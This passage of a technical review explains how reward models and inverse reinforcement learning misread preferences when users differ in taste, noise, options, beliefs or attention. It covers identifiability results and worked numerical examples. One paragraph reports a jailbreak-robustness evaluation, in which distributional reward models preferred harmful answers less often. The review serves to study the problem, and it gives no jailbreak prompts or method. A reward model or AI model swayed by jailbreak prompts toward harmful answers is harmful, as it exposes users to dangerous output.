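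Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated separate reward functions for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest mean reward, but the Borda count winner was the next mildest answer, which each group ranked second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight between the answers was enough to change the Borda winner. The example shows that the problem can occur with realistic preferences, but it is little evidence of how common the problem is, because they selected the question as an illustration.

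For chatbots, the alternatives usually come from a language model, which may produce the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues explain that such near-duplicates can change the fitted rewards even though they add almost no information about what people want. In the 60–40 example, for instance, both groups rank c directly below b, as they might if c were a clumsier wording of b, and adding c lifts b above a. One remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents, so that near-copies share a weight. The outcome then depends on how the developers measure similarity.

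Logs can also imply a different ranking from comparisons of the same options by the same people. If a website shows a, b and c together, 60% of the users click a and 40% click b. A softmax fit to that log puts a ahead of b by 0.41, whereas the pairwise survey put b ahead by 0.31. An analyst who assumes homogeneity would have to conclude that people's preferences had changed or that one of the datasets was faulty.

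### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to notice that a single reward function is hiding something. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a distribution of rewards instead of one number. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

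where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed reward values. An option that people disagree about should get a wide distribution. For a whole dataset, the method computes r², the variance of the mean rewards divided by that variance plus the average variance within options. A low r² means that much of the variation in reward comes from something the model cannot see.

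The researchers tried the method on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators had compared chatbot answers. The annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. At first the models could predict from the prompt which criterion applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the combined data. With fixed values, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

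The method therefore detected that the data mixed two criteria, although no label indicated this. The test was fairly easy because the researchers created the conflict themselves and split the data evenly between the two criteria. The original annotators were following different instructions and did not necessarily have different values. The r² values for single criteria were also well below 1, so a low value can come from ordinary noise. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion.

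The wider distributions helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward function trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. Judging answers by the mean of their distribution was no better, at 30% and 32% for the two versions. Judging them by the bottom 1% of the distribution, which penalises answers that the two criteria disagree about, reduced the figure to 20% and 13%. This method picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts about 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward function.

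### Averages that belong to no user

Maximum-entropy IRL fits a reward function by matching feature averages instead of win rates, with similar consequences. For example, suppose two towns are connected by three 10 km routes, one all motorway, one all country road, and one half of each. Half of the drivers always take the motorway and half always take the country road. The logged trips average 5 km of each road type, although no driver has ever taken the mixed route.

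The fit reproduces this average by giving motorway and country kilometres the same weight. All three routes then have equal rewards, so the model predicts that a third of all trips will use the mixed route.

Pooling also undermines the guarantee that an imitator who matches a user's feature averages does as well as that user. Suppose the motorway drivers value each kilometre of motorway at 1 and each kilometre of country road at 0, and the other drivers do the reverse. Each driver's own route scores 10 by that driver's values, but an imitator who matches the pooled averages scores 5 by either group's values.

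Letting the noise scale vary between people does not solve this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard method for learning from several people, which gives each person a different noise level but assumes that they all share one reward function. Under that assumption, everyone has the same favourite route, however erratically they drive, so the method cannot represent both groups in this example.

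### When the error is small

The problem in these examples arises because the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities isn't a straight line. If it were, averaging probabilities would be the same as averaging rewards. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, where a reward difference of d, in units of noise, gives a probability of about 1/2 + d/4. For d = 1, this approximation gives 75% and the curve gives 73%. For d = 2, the approximation gives 100%, while the curve gives 88%.

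Shirali and colleagues express the error with a Taylor expansion. If users' reward differences have mean m and variance v, the share of choices in the pooled data is approximately

F(m) + ½ F″(m) · v

where F is the logistic function and F″ measures its curvature. The ordinary fit treats the share as if it were F(m) alone. It comes close to the mean reward if users differ little (small v) or if the relevant part of the curve is nearly straight (small F″).

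The example in which 80% of users prefer B by 1 and 20% prefer A by 10 shows how much the pooled estimate depends on the noise. The next table gives this estimate for different noise scales, converted back into the original units. The mean reward difference is 1.2 in favour of A at every noise scale.

| Noise scale | Share choosing A | A's lead in the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
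| 3 | 52.7% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 52.6% | 1.05 |
| 30 | 51.0% | 1.18 |

Noisier choices bring the pooled reward closer to the mean of users' rewards but make it harder to estimate. At a noise scale of 10, an analyst needs about 1,400 choices to tell a share of 52.6% from an even split. Users whose choices are less noisy are easier to learn from individually, but the pooled reward misrepresents them most.

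Larger differences between users can be harmless if only the ranking of options matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward function ranks options by their mean reward if users' deviations from the mean are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each. This holds for all but some unusual distributions. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting the condition. Students' views of the Pell Grant do not, because they vary far more than views of other advice, and the few students who deviate most all deviate in the same direction. Where the condition fails, generally no method can recover the mean reward from anonymous comparisons.

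## Can the data distinguish different users from noisy ones?

If a website's left and right buttons each get half of the clicks, several explanations fit. Every user may be indifferent and click at random. Half of the users may firmly want left and the other half right. Or most users may want neither button, and click one at random because the page gives them no way to decline. The designer should ignore the split in the first case, personalise the page in the second and offer something else in the third.

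Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous choices can settle which explanation is right. Choices are anonymous if nothing in the data links those that came from the same person. The proof codes a choice of left as +1, right as −1 and a non-answer as 0. Each person has an average answer m, which is what their answers would average out to if they faced the question many times, and a probability a of having no answer. Three numbers then describe the population:

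- μ, the average direction, is the mean of m over all people.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between people.
- α, the share of hidden non-answers, is the mean of a.

A user who picks left 90% of the time has m = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A forced choice turns each non-answer into a coin flip, so left gets a share of (1 + μ)/2. This share is all that anonymous choices can reveal about the question, and it depends on neither τ nor α. Every combination is possible that satisfies

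α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits exist because a person's lean can come only from their real answers, so someone who has no answer 40% of the time has an m between −0.6 and 0.6. An even split gives μ = 0, which is compatible with τ = α = 0 (everyone clicks at random), with τ = 1 (two unanimous camps) and with α = 1 (nobody wants either button). If 70% of the choices go to left, μ is 0.4 and τ can still be anything from 0 to 0.84, and the split determines τ and α only when every choice goes to the same button.

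Because two such populations produce the same data, any statistical test for telling them apart reaches a given verdict equally often for both, so it errs at least half of the time on one of them. This is a best case, because it assumes that undecided people choose each button equally often. If they tend to click the left one, the data no longer determine even μ.

### Asking the same person twice

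Suppose again that half of the users choose left 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Two users picked at random disagree 50% of the time, as they would if everyone clicked at random. But if the same user answers twice, the two answers differ only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone clicked at random.

| Population | Two strangers disagree | One person's repeats disagree | τ |
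|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half choose left 90% of the time, half 10% | 50% | 18% | 0.64 |
| Half always choose left, half never do | 50% | 0% | 1 |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates is always half of the persistent disagreement. In the middle row, the gap is 0.32 and τ is 0.64. If Y₁ and Y₂ are one person's two answers, the same result is

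τ = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ²

The product Y₁Y₂ is +1 when the answers match and −1 when they differ. In the middle row, its average is therefore 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and μ is 0. A company would need to question only some of its users twice. If it already knows μ from its ordinary data, it could estimate this τ from 100 pairs of repeated answers with a standard error of about 0.08.

A "neither" button directly reveals hidden non-answers that repeating a question cannot, because a person who clicks at random when neither option suits them looks the same across repeats as one who likes both equally. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of question, for which the right response to disagreement was to treat it as noise, to personalise, or to ask further. Repeats alone could not separate the questions that needed further asking from noise, and a "neither" button alone could not separate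 noise from the questions that called for personalising. With both, their procedure reliably identified all three kinds. They generated the data from their own model, so the simulation is a check on the mathematics but gives little evidence of how real people respond to repeated questions.

Persistent disagreement can have causes other than different rewards. Some annotators may have understood the instructions differently, and will continue to do so. Different noise scales are also enough to cause it. For example, the two picture-lovers from the first section have the same rewards but click the picture 88% and 62% of the time, and an even mix of them has a τ of about 0.07. But if the overall split is even (μ is 0) and τ is not 0, some people lean left and others lean right, and differences in noise cannot produce that from a shared reward function.

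All of this assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know who the person is, which may not hold if people remember their first answer. Suppose nobody has any preference, but 64% of people remember their first answer and repeat it, while the rest click at random again. Strangers then disagree 50% of the time and repeats disagree 18% of the time, exactly as in the population with two camps. Leaving a few weeks between the questions and swapping the positions of the options should help, though people may really change their minds if the gap is long enough.

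The opposite error occurs when several people share an account. If a child and an adult use the same tablet at random times, the panda query will lead to a click on a picture one day and on an article the next. The data will look as if they came from one person with no preference, even though both users have firm preferences.

### What repeats reveal about the mean reward

A designer who has to show everyone the same option may want the one with the highest mean reward, but anonymous choices can't generally identify it. In an earlier example, 80% of users prefer B by 1 unit and 20% prefer A by 10, so A's mean reward is 1.2 units higher, yet users choose B 58% of the time. If everyone instead preferred B by 0.34 units, users would still choose B 58% of the time, but B would have the higher mean reward. The two populations produce the same data, so no method can pick the right option for both.

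Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises under any continuous rule linking rewards to choice probabilities, even with only two options and two user types. In one proof, they multiply every user's rewards by a large number γ, then add indifferent users until the original ones make up only 1/γ of the population. This leaves the mean reward unchanged. For example, if everyone prefers A by 1 unit, A wins 73% of the time. If one user in a hundred prefers A by 100 units and the rest don't care, the mean difference is still 1, but A wins only 50.5% of the time. As γ grows, the choices become indistinguishable from coin flips. The same construction works for the opposite ranking, so an algorithm would have to infer opposite rankings from nearly identical data.

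Pairs of choices by the same user help somewhat. The ordinary fit ignores the correction term ½F″(m)·v, where F is again the logistic function and m and v are now the mean and variance of users' reward differences. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot learn v from anonymous data. With two choices per user, one can estimate how much the choice probability p varies between users, and then use

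v ≈ Var(p) / F′(m)²

They don't need anyone to answer the same question twice. They train a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, then use it to predict how often one person would give the same answer to a repeated question. This avoids the memory problem, provided the model's predictions hold for repeated questions.

The formula is only an approximation. For the users at 90% and 10%, Var(p) is 0.16 and F′(0) is ¼, which gives v ≈ 2.56. The true value is 4.83, since the reward differences are 2.20 and −2.20. The logistic curve flattens for strong preferences, so the formula underestimates how much rewards vary. In the example with the 80% majority, the correction moves the estimate of A's lead from −0.34 to about −0.55, away from the true mean of 1.2. A small correction of this kind makes sense when users differ moderately, but it is unreliable when a minority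 has extreme preferences.

An analyst who knows the user types can identify the mean reward by having one member of each type label every comparison. Shirali and colleagues do this using only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one type prefers A by 3 units and an equally common type prefers B by 1. Among the unanimous verdicts, the log-odds of A over B are 3 − 1 = 2, and dividing by the number of types gives the correct mean of 1. This method can discard most of the data. With ten types that are each evenly divided on a question, only one set of labels in 512 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, no consistent method of training a chatbot directly on such labels can use the disagreements. Using all the data requires a separate reward function for each type.

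### Choosing among three options

People seldom answer the same question twice, and asking many people many different questions does not make up for this when each person makes a single choice between two options. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) show this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights β that vary between people, and ask whether the choices of unlimited users determine the distribution of β.

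Suppose half of the users have the weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. If a user from the first half chooses A over B with probability p, a user from the second half does so with probability 1 − p. Overall, A is therefore chosen half of the time. This is true for every pair of options and every β, including zero, so no list of two-way questions can distinguish two opposed groups from a population that is indifferent to everything.

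Their remedy is to offer three options, such as a short, a medium and a long answer. The table shows how often each answer would be the favourite if half of the users gained 2 units of reward with each step up in length and the other half lost 2 units.

| Users | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who like length | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| Those who dislike length | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Both halves together | 44% | 12% | 44% |
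| Indifferent users, for comparison | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The mixed population and the indifferent one would both split 50–50 in comparisons of two answers, but their choices differ visibly when there are three. Someone who picks the long answer prefers it to both the short and the medium one, so a single choice contains two comparisons known to come from the same person. We can also infer from the shares how strong the preferences are. If each step were worth 1 unit instead of 2, the shares for the short, medium and long answers would be 38%, 24% and 38%.

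This reasoning depends on the reward formula. A single group of users who all disliked medium-length answers could produce the same 44%, 12% and 44%, but the formula excludes that explanation because a weighted sum with length as its only feature can't rank the medium answer last. An analyst who is unsure of the formula could add two-way comparisons to distinguish the two cases. Users who all disliked medium-length answers would reject them 79% of the time, while the two camps together would split evenly.

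The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from 2012 work by the economist Jeremy Fox and others, has three further conditions. Very extreme weights must be rare enough, the features of the options must vary freely in every direction around zero, and the options people see must be unrelated to their preferences. Randomly assigning questions to annotators can ensure the last condition. It often fails in ordinary logs, because people search for what they like and many websites tailor what they show them.

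To test the theory, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user chose once from either two or three phrases describing character traits. An algorithm that estimates hidden types then trained a language model for each type. For the two opposed personalities, the best of these models predicted preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy after training on two-way choices, and 58% for both after training on three-way choices. Models trained on large amounts of data with the personalities labelled reached 76% and 77%. The third option helped, but much less than knowing each user's personality. Identifiability assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee good estimates from the data a company has.

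Two-way choices can better distinguish different users if the analyst can assume that there are only a few types. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry types is generically identifiable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that this means the data determine the types' reward functions, up to the arbitrary naming of the types, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. Exact mirror images are among the exceptions. The types can be identified because mixing them affects how comparisons fit together. For example, log-odds may fail to add up across three options. These effects can be tiny, as they were for the two similar users in the previous section, and a single type of user who departs slightly from the Bradley-Terry rule could produce the same effects.

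An analyst can also identify each person's preferences separately. If one person makes many choices between different pairs, their log-odds give a set of linear equations in β. Chidambaram and colleagues note that these equations have a unique solution once the pairs differ along as many independent directions as there are features. This requires a lot of data from each person, because a realistic reward function for chatbot answers has many features.

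### Rating against fixed thresholds

Comparisons show which option a person prefers, but not how good either one is. This matters for methods like distributional preference learning, which measure disagreement by the spread of an option's rewards. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons can't determine the constant or the scale of normally distributed rewards, just as they can't for a single user's reward function. Adding the same constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, changes no prediction. A fitted standard deviation of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself and can't usefully be compared with one from another fit.

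Their solution is to add two anchor labels to each answer, which record whether its reward exceeds a low threshold c₁ and a high threshold c₂. One might think of them as "acceptable" and "excellent". Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of labels that place the answer above each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution reaches those shares. Then the standard deviation s and the mean r follow from

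s = (c₂ − c₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = c₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer labelled acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s and r are both 1. An answer with rates of 69% and 50% has z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so s is 2 and r is still 1. The two answers are equally good on average, but opinions about the second vary twice as much.

Everyone has to apply the same thresholds. If one annotator calls a tenth of all answers excellent and another calls half of them excellent, the difference in strictness will count as disagreement about the answers. The standard deviation also combines variation between people with variation in each person's own judgement, so separating different users from noisy ones would still require repeated judgements from the same person. In experiments on four datasets of diverging preferences, Fang and colleagues took the anchor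 labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The labels improved the fitted reward functions and the chatbots trained with those functions, but the experiments don't show that human ratings would meet the assumptions.

### Lasting differences and habit

Logs have the advantage that they usually link each user's choices over time. Economists call such data a panel. But a user's choices are rarely independent, since what people did yesterday affects what they do today. If those who clicked a picture last time are more likely to click one now, they may be people who like pictures, or the last click may have made the next one more likely, for instance by teaching them where the pictures are. The economist James Heckman drew attention to this distinction in 1981, calling the first explanation heterogeneity and the second state dependence. A website that shows pictures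 first for a month can turn users with no lasting preference into picture-clickers, and its operators may then take that habit as proof that they were right to show pictures first.

Two choices per user cannot separate the explanations, as the example of people who repeat a remembered answer showed, but three can, at least when only one explanation applies to the whole population. In the next table, the first population consists of the two camps that choose left 90% and 10% of the time. In the second, nobody has a lasting preference, but each choice matches the previous one 82% of the time.

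| Three choices in a row | Two camps | Habit only |
|---|---|---|
| No switch (such as left, left, left) | 73% | 67% |
| One switch (such as left, left, right) | 18% | 30% |
| Two switches (such as left, right, left) | 9% | 3% |

When each user has a fixed probability of choosing left, the order of the choices carries no information, so "left, left, right" is as common as "left, right, left". Habit makes sequences with fewer switches more common.

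Real users probably have both lasting preferences and habits, so the analyst needs more periods of data. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) studies populations made up of a limited number of hidden types. In a simple case, three periods are enough to identify the types if some observed circumstance, such as a price, takes at least as many values as there are types, and if the types differ enough in how they respond to changes in it. When choices also depend on the previous choice, the paper uses six periods.

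Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in the six-period argument. The argument recovers the types' behaviour separately for each previous choice, but doesn't establish which results belong to the same type. Suppose one type clicks a picture 90% of the time after a picture and the other 30%, while after an article the two rates are 60% and 20%. The argument doesn't establish whether the type with the 90% rate is the one with the 60% rate or the 20% rate. To separate lasting taste from habit, the analyst can write a type's log-odds of clicking a picture as λ after an article and λ + ρ after a picture, where λ is the type's lasting inclination and ρ is the effect of the last choice.

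| Pairing | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| 90% with 60%, 30% with 20% | λ = 0.41, ρ = 1.79 | λ = −1.39, ρ = 0.54 |
| 90% with 20%, 30% with 60% | λ = −1.39, ρ = 3.58 | λ = 0.41, ρ = −1.25 |

In the first pairing, both types have some degree of habit, whereas in the second, one has a very strong habit and the other prefers a change.

Higgins and Jochmans close the gap and need only four consecutive choices per user, under three conditions:

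- From every starting point, the types' probabilities for the next choice are different enough that none is a weighted combination of the others. This requires at least as many possible observations per period as there are types.
- For every starting point, there is some set of routes back to it that distinguishes each type from the others.
- Some state connects to every other state by a route that all types sometimes take. This makes it possible to match up the types.

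If behaviour depends on the last p choices instead of only the last one, the data must cover 3 + p periods. Longer records also allow more types. With two options per period, four periods are enough for two types and six periods for four types.

These results still assume a limited number of types that never change. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) shows that without a limit on the number of types, an analyst using one family of models can still estimate the parameters that everyone shares, but may only be able to bound the distribution of lasting differences. Bunting (2022), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, gives conditions under which even short panels identify a continuous distribution. Panels can also help when users have different options and the analyst can't see them.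 According to *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), an analyst can identify how common each set of options is if each person chooses at least three times from a set that stays the same, and different sets lead to sufficiently different choices.

The table lists what unlimited data of each kind would identify if the stated assumptions hold.

| Data | What they identify | What remains open |
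|---|---|---|
| Anonymous choices between two options | The average direction on each question | Persistent disagreement, hidden non-answers and, in general, the mean reward |
| The same, from exactly two Bradley-Terry types | Both types' reward functions, with rare exceptions | Mirror-image types, and who belongs to which type |
| Choices with a "neither" button | The average direction and the share of non-answers | Persistent disagreement |
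| Two independent answers per person to the same question | Persistent disagreement | Hidden non-answers, and whether people differ in reward, noise or beliefs |
| One choice per person from three or more varied options | The distribution of feature weights in the population | Which person has which weights |
| Many varied two-way choices per person | Each person's feature weights, in units of their noise | Differences in noise scale |
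| Comparisons plus two anchor labels per answer | The mean and spread of each answer's reward | How much of the spread lies between people |
| Four consecutive choices per person, with dependence on the last one | Hidden types, their shares and the effect of the last choice | Why the types behave differently |

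## Does different behaviour mean different preferences?

Suppose one person goes out most evenings and another nearly always stays at home, and the pattern lasts for enough months to rule out chance. A typical IRL method would infer that the second person values being at home more. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, that this person may instead have children to look after or no transport they can use. If transport is the obstacle, a new bus route would help them go out more, but it wouldn't change the behaviour of someone who stays in because they like quiet evenings.

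Tran and colleagues also describe a driver who takes a detour around a toll road. The driver may dislike paying, have to drop a child at school first, lack access to a vehicle for part of the trip, or not know about the road. Other drivers may have congested the toll road, or the GPS record may have a gap. A flexible enough reward function can fit the detour in all six cases, but in five of them it will misdescribe the driver's attitude to tolls.

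### Options and beliefs

Suppose two people both value an evening out 2 units above an evening at home, with a noise scale of 1. Each would go out on 88% of evenings if they could go out every evening. But one of them depends on a bus that runs on only 40% of evenings, and so goes out on 35%. An analyst who assumes that this person could have gone out every evening will wrongly estimate that they value staying home 0.61 units above going out. More data of the same kind will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong preference.

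Mistaken beliefs cause similar errors. Suppose two commuters each value an on-time bus at 4 units, a late bus at 0 and walking at 3. The bus is on time 90% of the time. One commuter knows this, expects 3.6 units from the bus, and takes it on 65% of days. The other thinks it is on time half the time, expects 2 units, and takes it on 27% of days. An analyst who assumes that both know the true figure will infer that the second commuter values an on-time bus at only 2.2 units.

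Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's expectations match what really happens. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It appeals to analysts because it lets them estimate beliefs from the log instead of asking people about them. In a model with ten states and three actions, a person's behaviour provides only 20 independent choice probabilities. Their beliefs about what follows each action consist of 270 independent probabilities, and their rewards are also unknown. Under rational expectations, the analyst can estimate all 270 from recorded transitions, so only the rewards remain unknown.

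Some newer IRL methods never estimate the transition probabilities, but Rawat and Rust explain that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations, because they learn from the transitions that actually occurred. Rawat and Rust consider the assumption potentially dubious, and cite laboratory experiments that trace people's poor decisions to beliefs that violate Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The assumption also implies that everyone in the same situation has the same expectations, so when users' beliefs differ, the model has to attribute the difference to something else, usually the reward.

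### Noise and the strength of preferences

Even when people have the same options and beliefs, their choices don't reveal who cares more. The logistic formula depends only on reward differences divided by the noise scale, so doubling all rewards and the noise scale changes nothing:

(2r(A) − 2r(B)) / 2σ = (r(A) − r(B)) / σ

This also holds for sequences of choices, because doubling σ and every reward doubles every Q-value. Fixing σ at 1 only sets the units when there is one user, but with several users it also assumes something about how their preferences compare.

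Suppose a website can show only one result for "panda". A child clicks the picture 88% of the time and an adult clicks the article 73% of the time. With a noise scale of 1 for both, the picture is worth 2 units more to the child and the article 1 unit more to the adult, so the picture gives the higher total. If the adult's noise scale is instead 3, which fits the clicks equally well, the article is worth 3 units more to the adult and gives the higher total.

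Choices reveal how one person trades one thing against another. If a driver loses half a unit of reward per minute and one unit per left turn, they will drive up to two extra minutes to avoid a turn, and this rate is the same whatever units the analyst uses for reward. The analyst can therefore use it to tell whether one driver would give up more minutes than another. To add up the two drivers' gains, though, the analyst has to assume a common scale. One option is to assume that a minute matters equally to both, which is doubtful if one is retired and the other is late for work. Another is to assume that the gap between the best and worst options is equally large for everyone. These assumptions can lead to different decisions, and choices alone can't show which is right.

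Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let rationality vary but keep one reward function for everyone. In their model, the probability that a person with characteristics x, such as age or expertise, prefers answer A to B is

1 / (1 + exp(−s(x) · (r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality scale s(x) is the inverse of the noise scale. The method models it as s(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x), where ψ₀ and ψ are known functions, and estimates the weights γ together with the reward function. It requires that ψ₀ is not zero everywhere, because otherwise doubling γ and halving all rewards would leave every prediction unchanged. Including ψ₀ fixes the unit of reward, provided γ·ψ(x) can't reproduce ψ₀(x). If ψ₀ is 1 for everyone and ψ also includes a constant, the two constants merge and the unit is again undetermined.

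If people differ only in their noise, one group's log-odds must be the same multiple of another's on every question, and this can be tested. The table shows the share of people who chose the first of two answers.

| Question | Group 1 | Group 2, if it has the same rewards and twice the noise | Group 2, if it has different rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 27% |
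| 3 | 27% | 38% | 73% |

The noisier group's log-odds are all half of group 1's. The log-odds in the last column aren't a constant multiple of group 1's, so the analyst can reject the idea that those two groups differ only in noise. Finding a constant multiple wouldn't confirm that two groups differ only in noise, because people who want the same things as group 1 but half as strongly would give the same answers as the noisier group.

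The model also allows s(x) to be negative, which means a person tends to choose the answer with the lower reward. Liu and colleagues interpret this as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. But if children and adults want opposite things on every question, a model with a shared reward function will give whichever group the analyst used as the baseline a scale of 1 and the other a scale of −1, so the other group will look adversarial.

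### Attention and skill

Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, and a user in a hurry may click either one. In Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, the chance that user j picks the first answer is

1/2 + η_j · (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of the whole population that would prefer the first answer, and η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing by coin flip) to 1 (paying full attention). The answers come from two language models, A and B. The average of p over a user's prompts is μ, the rate at which a fully attentive user would choose model A.

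Cai and Li give an example of two settings that predict the same choices. A user chooses A 60% of the time if μ = 0.6 and they pay full attention, or if μ = 1 and their attentiveness is 0.2. So the user may be careful and find A slightly better, or careless and find A better every time they look. One solution is to use prior knowledge, such as that μ is at most 0.7. In most of their analysis, Cai and Li instead assume that μ is known and the same for all users, and suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it by labelling a few dozen examples.

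With a shared μ, every difference between users counts as a difference in attention. If μ is 0.7, a user who chooses A half of the time appears to be answering at random, and a filter that keeps only attentive users will discard their answers. But this user may have read carefully and liked A and B equally often. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ differs, but the analyst then needs a way to find the groups without mistaking carelessness for a difference in preference.

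Attention can also vary from one comparison to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are nearly equal from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden, such as a subtle factual error. The log-odds of a choice in this model are

b + β·Δ

Δ is the difference in reward the person would recognise after full deliberation, β is how much attention they give the comparison, and b is a default tendency, such as favouring familiar formats.

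If a person has no default tendencies and pays equal attention to every comparison, β only rescales the rewards. Uneven attention can change their order. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see and the advantages of A are not, so people might choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Each majority picks the better answer, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first because B has the highest average win rate. If a second person had the same rewards but noticed every difference equally well, the fit to their choices would rank A first.

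Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Uneven attention stops the log-odds from adding up around a loop of comparisons. This mismatch accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average. The excess was statistically significant but small. As Xing acknowledges, it could also arise because the votes come from many people, and mixing users with different rewards stops log-odds from adding up too.

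Differences in skill matter most when some users are still learning. A new subscriber to a film service may try every genre before discovering that they like thrillers, and until then will look like someone with broad tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that what an observer can infer depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero, the observer can work out which option is best, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much better it is. If the learner follows the softmax rule and their estimates of the rewards converge to the true values, the observer can recover all the reward differences from how often the learner chooses each option. That calculation requires knowing the learner's noise scale, so it doesn't solve the problem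 of comparing two learners.

### Any reward can fit any behaviour

These cases are examples of a more general problem, described in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). A person's planner is the rule that turns their reward function into behaviour, and it includes all their biases and mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour and have to infer both the planner and the reward function. Without restrictions on the planner, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it.

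Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game between Alice and Bob to show that exactly opposite reward functions can lead to the same action. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he will.

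A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and mechanically follows a fixed list of actions.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
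- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour. Adding a few lines to a program that does this can turn it into any of these three explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation.

A sensible account of human bias is probably longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, an effect that is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture, but another of their results doesn't depend on it. If a planner and a reward function explain someone's behaviour, so do the negative reward function and a planner that undoes the negation. As long as the programming language can express such reversals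 briefly, the second description is hardly longer than the first, so choosing the simpler explanation can't establish whether people want something or its exact opposite.

For the same reason, behaviour alone never proves that two users have different preferences. An analyst can assign both users the same reward function and attribute the whole difference in behaviour to their planners, or treat both as perfectly rational and attribute it all to their rewards. Two users who behave identically could also have opposite preferences.

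The choice between such explanations makes no difference when predicting behaviour. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them to two physical theories that always make the same predictions, so either can be used. But a system that acts on someone's behalf has to choose one reward function to pursue, and pursuing the opposite of what the person wants could be disastrous.

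### What can narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Softmax is an assumption of this kind. *Human irrationality* (2021) cites evidence that reward inference improves with a more accurate model of human error.

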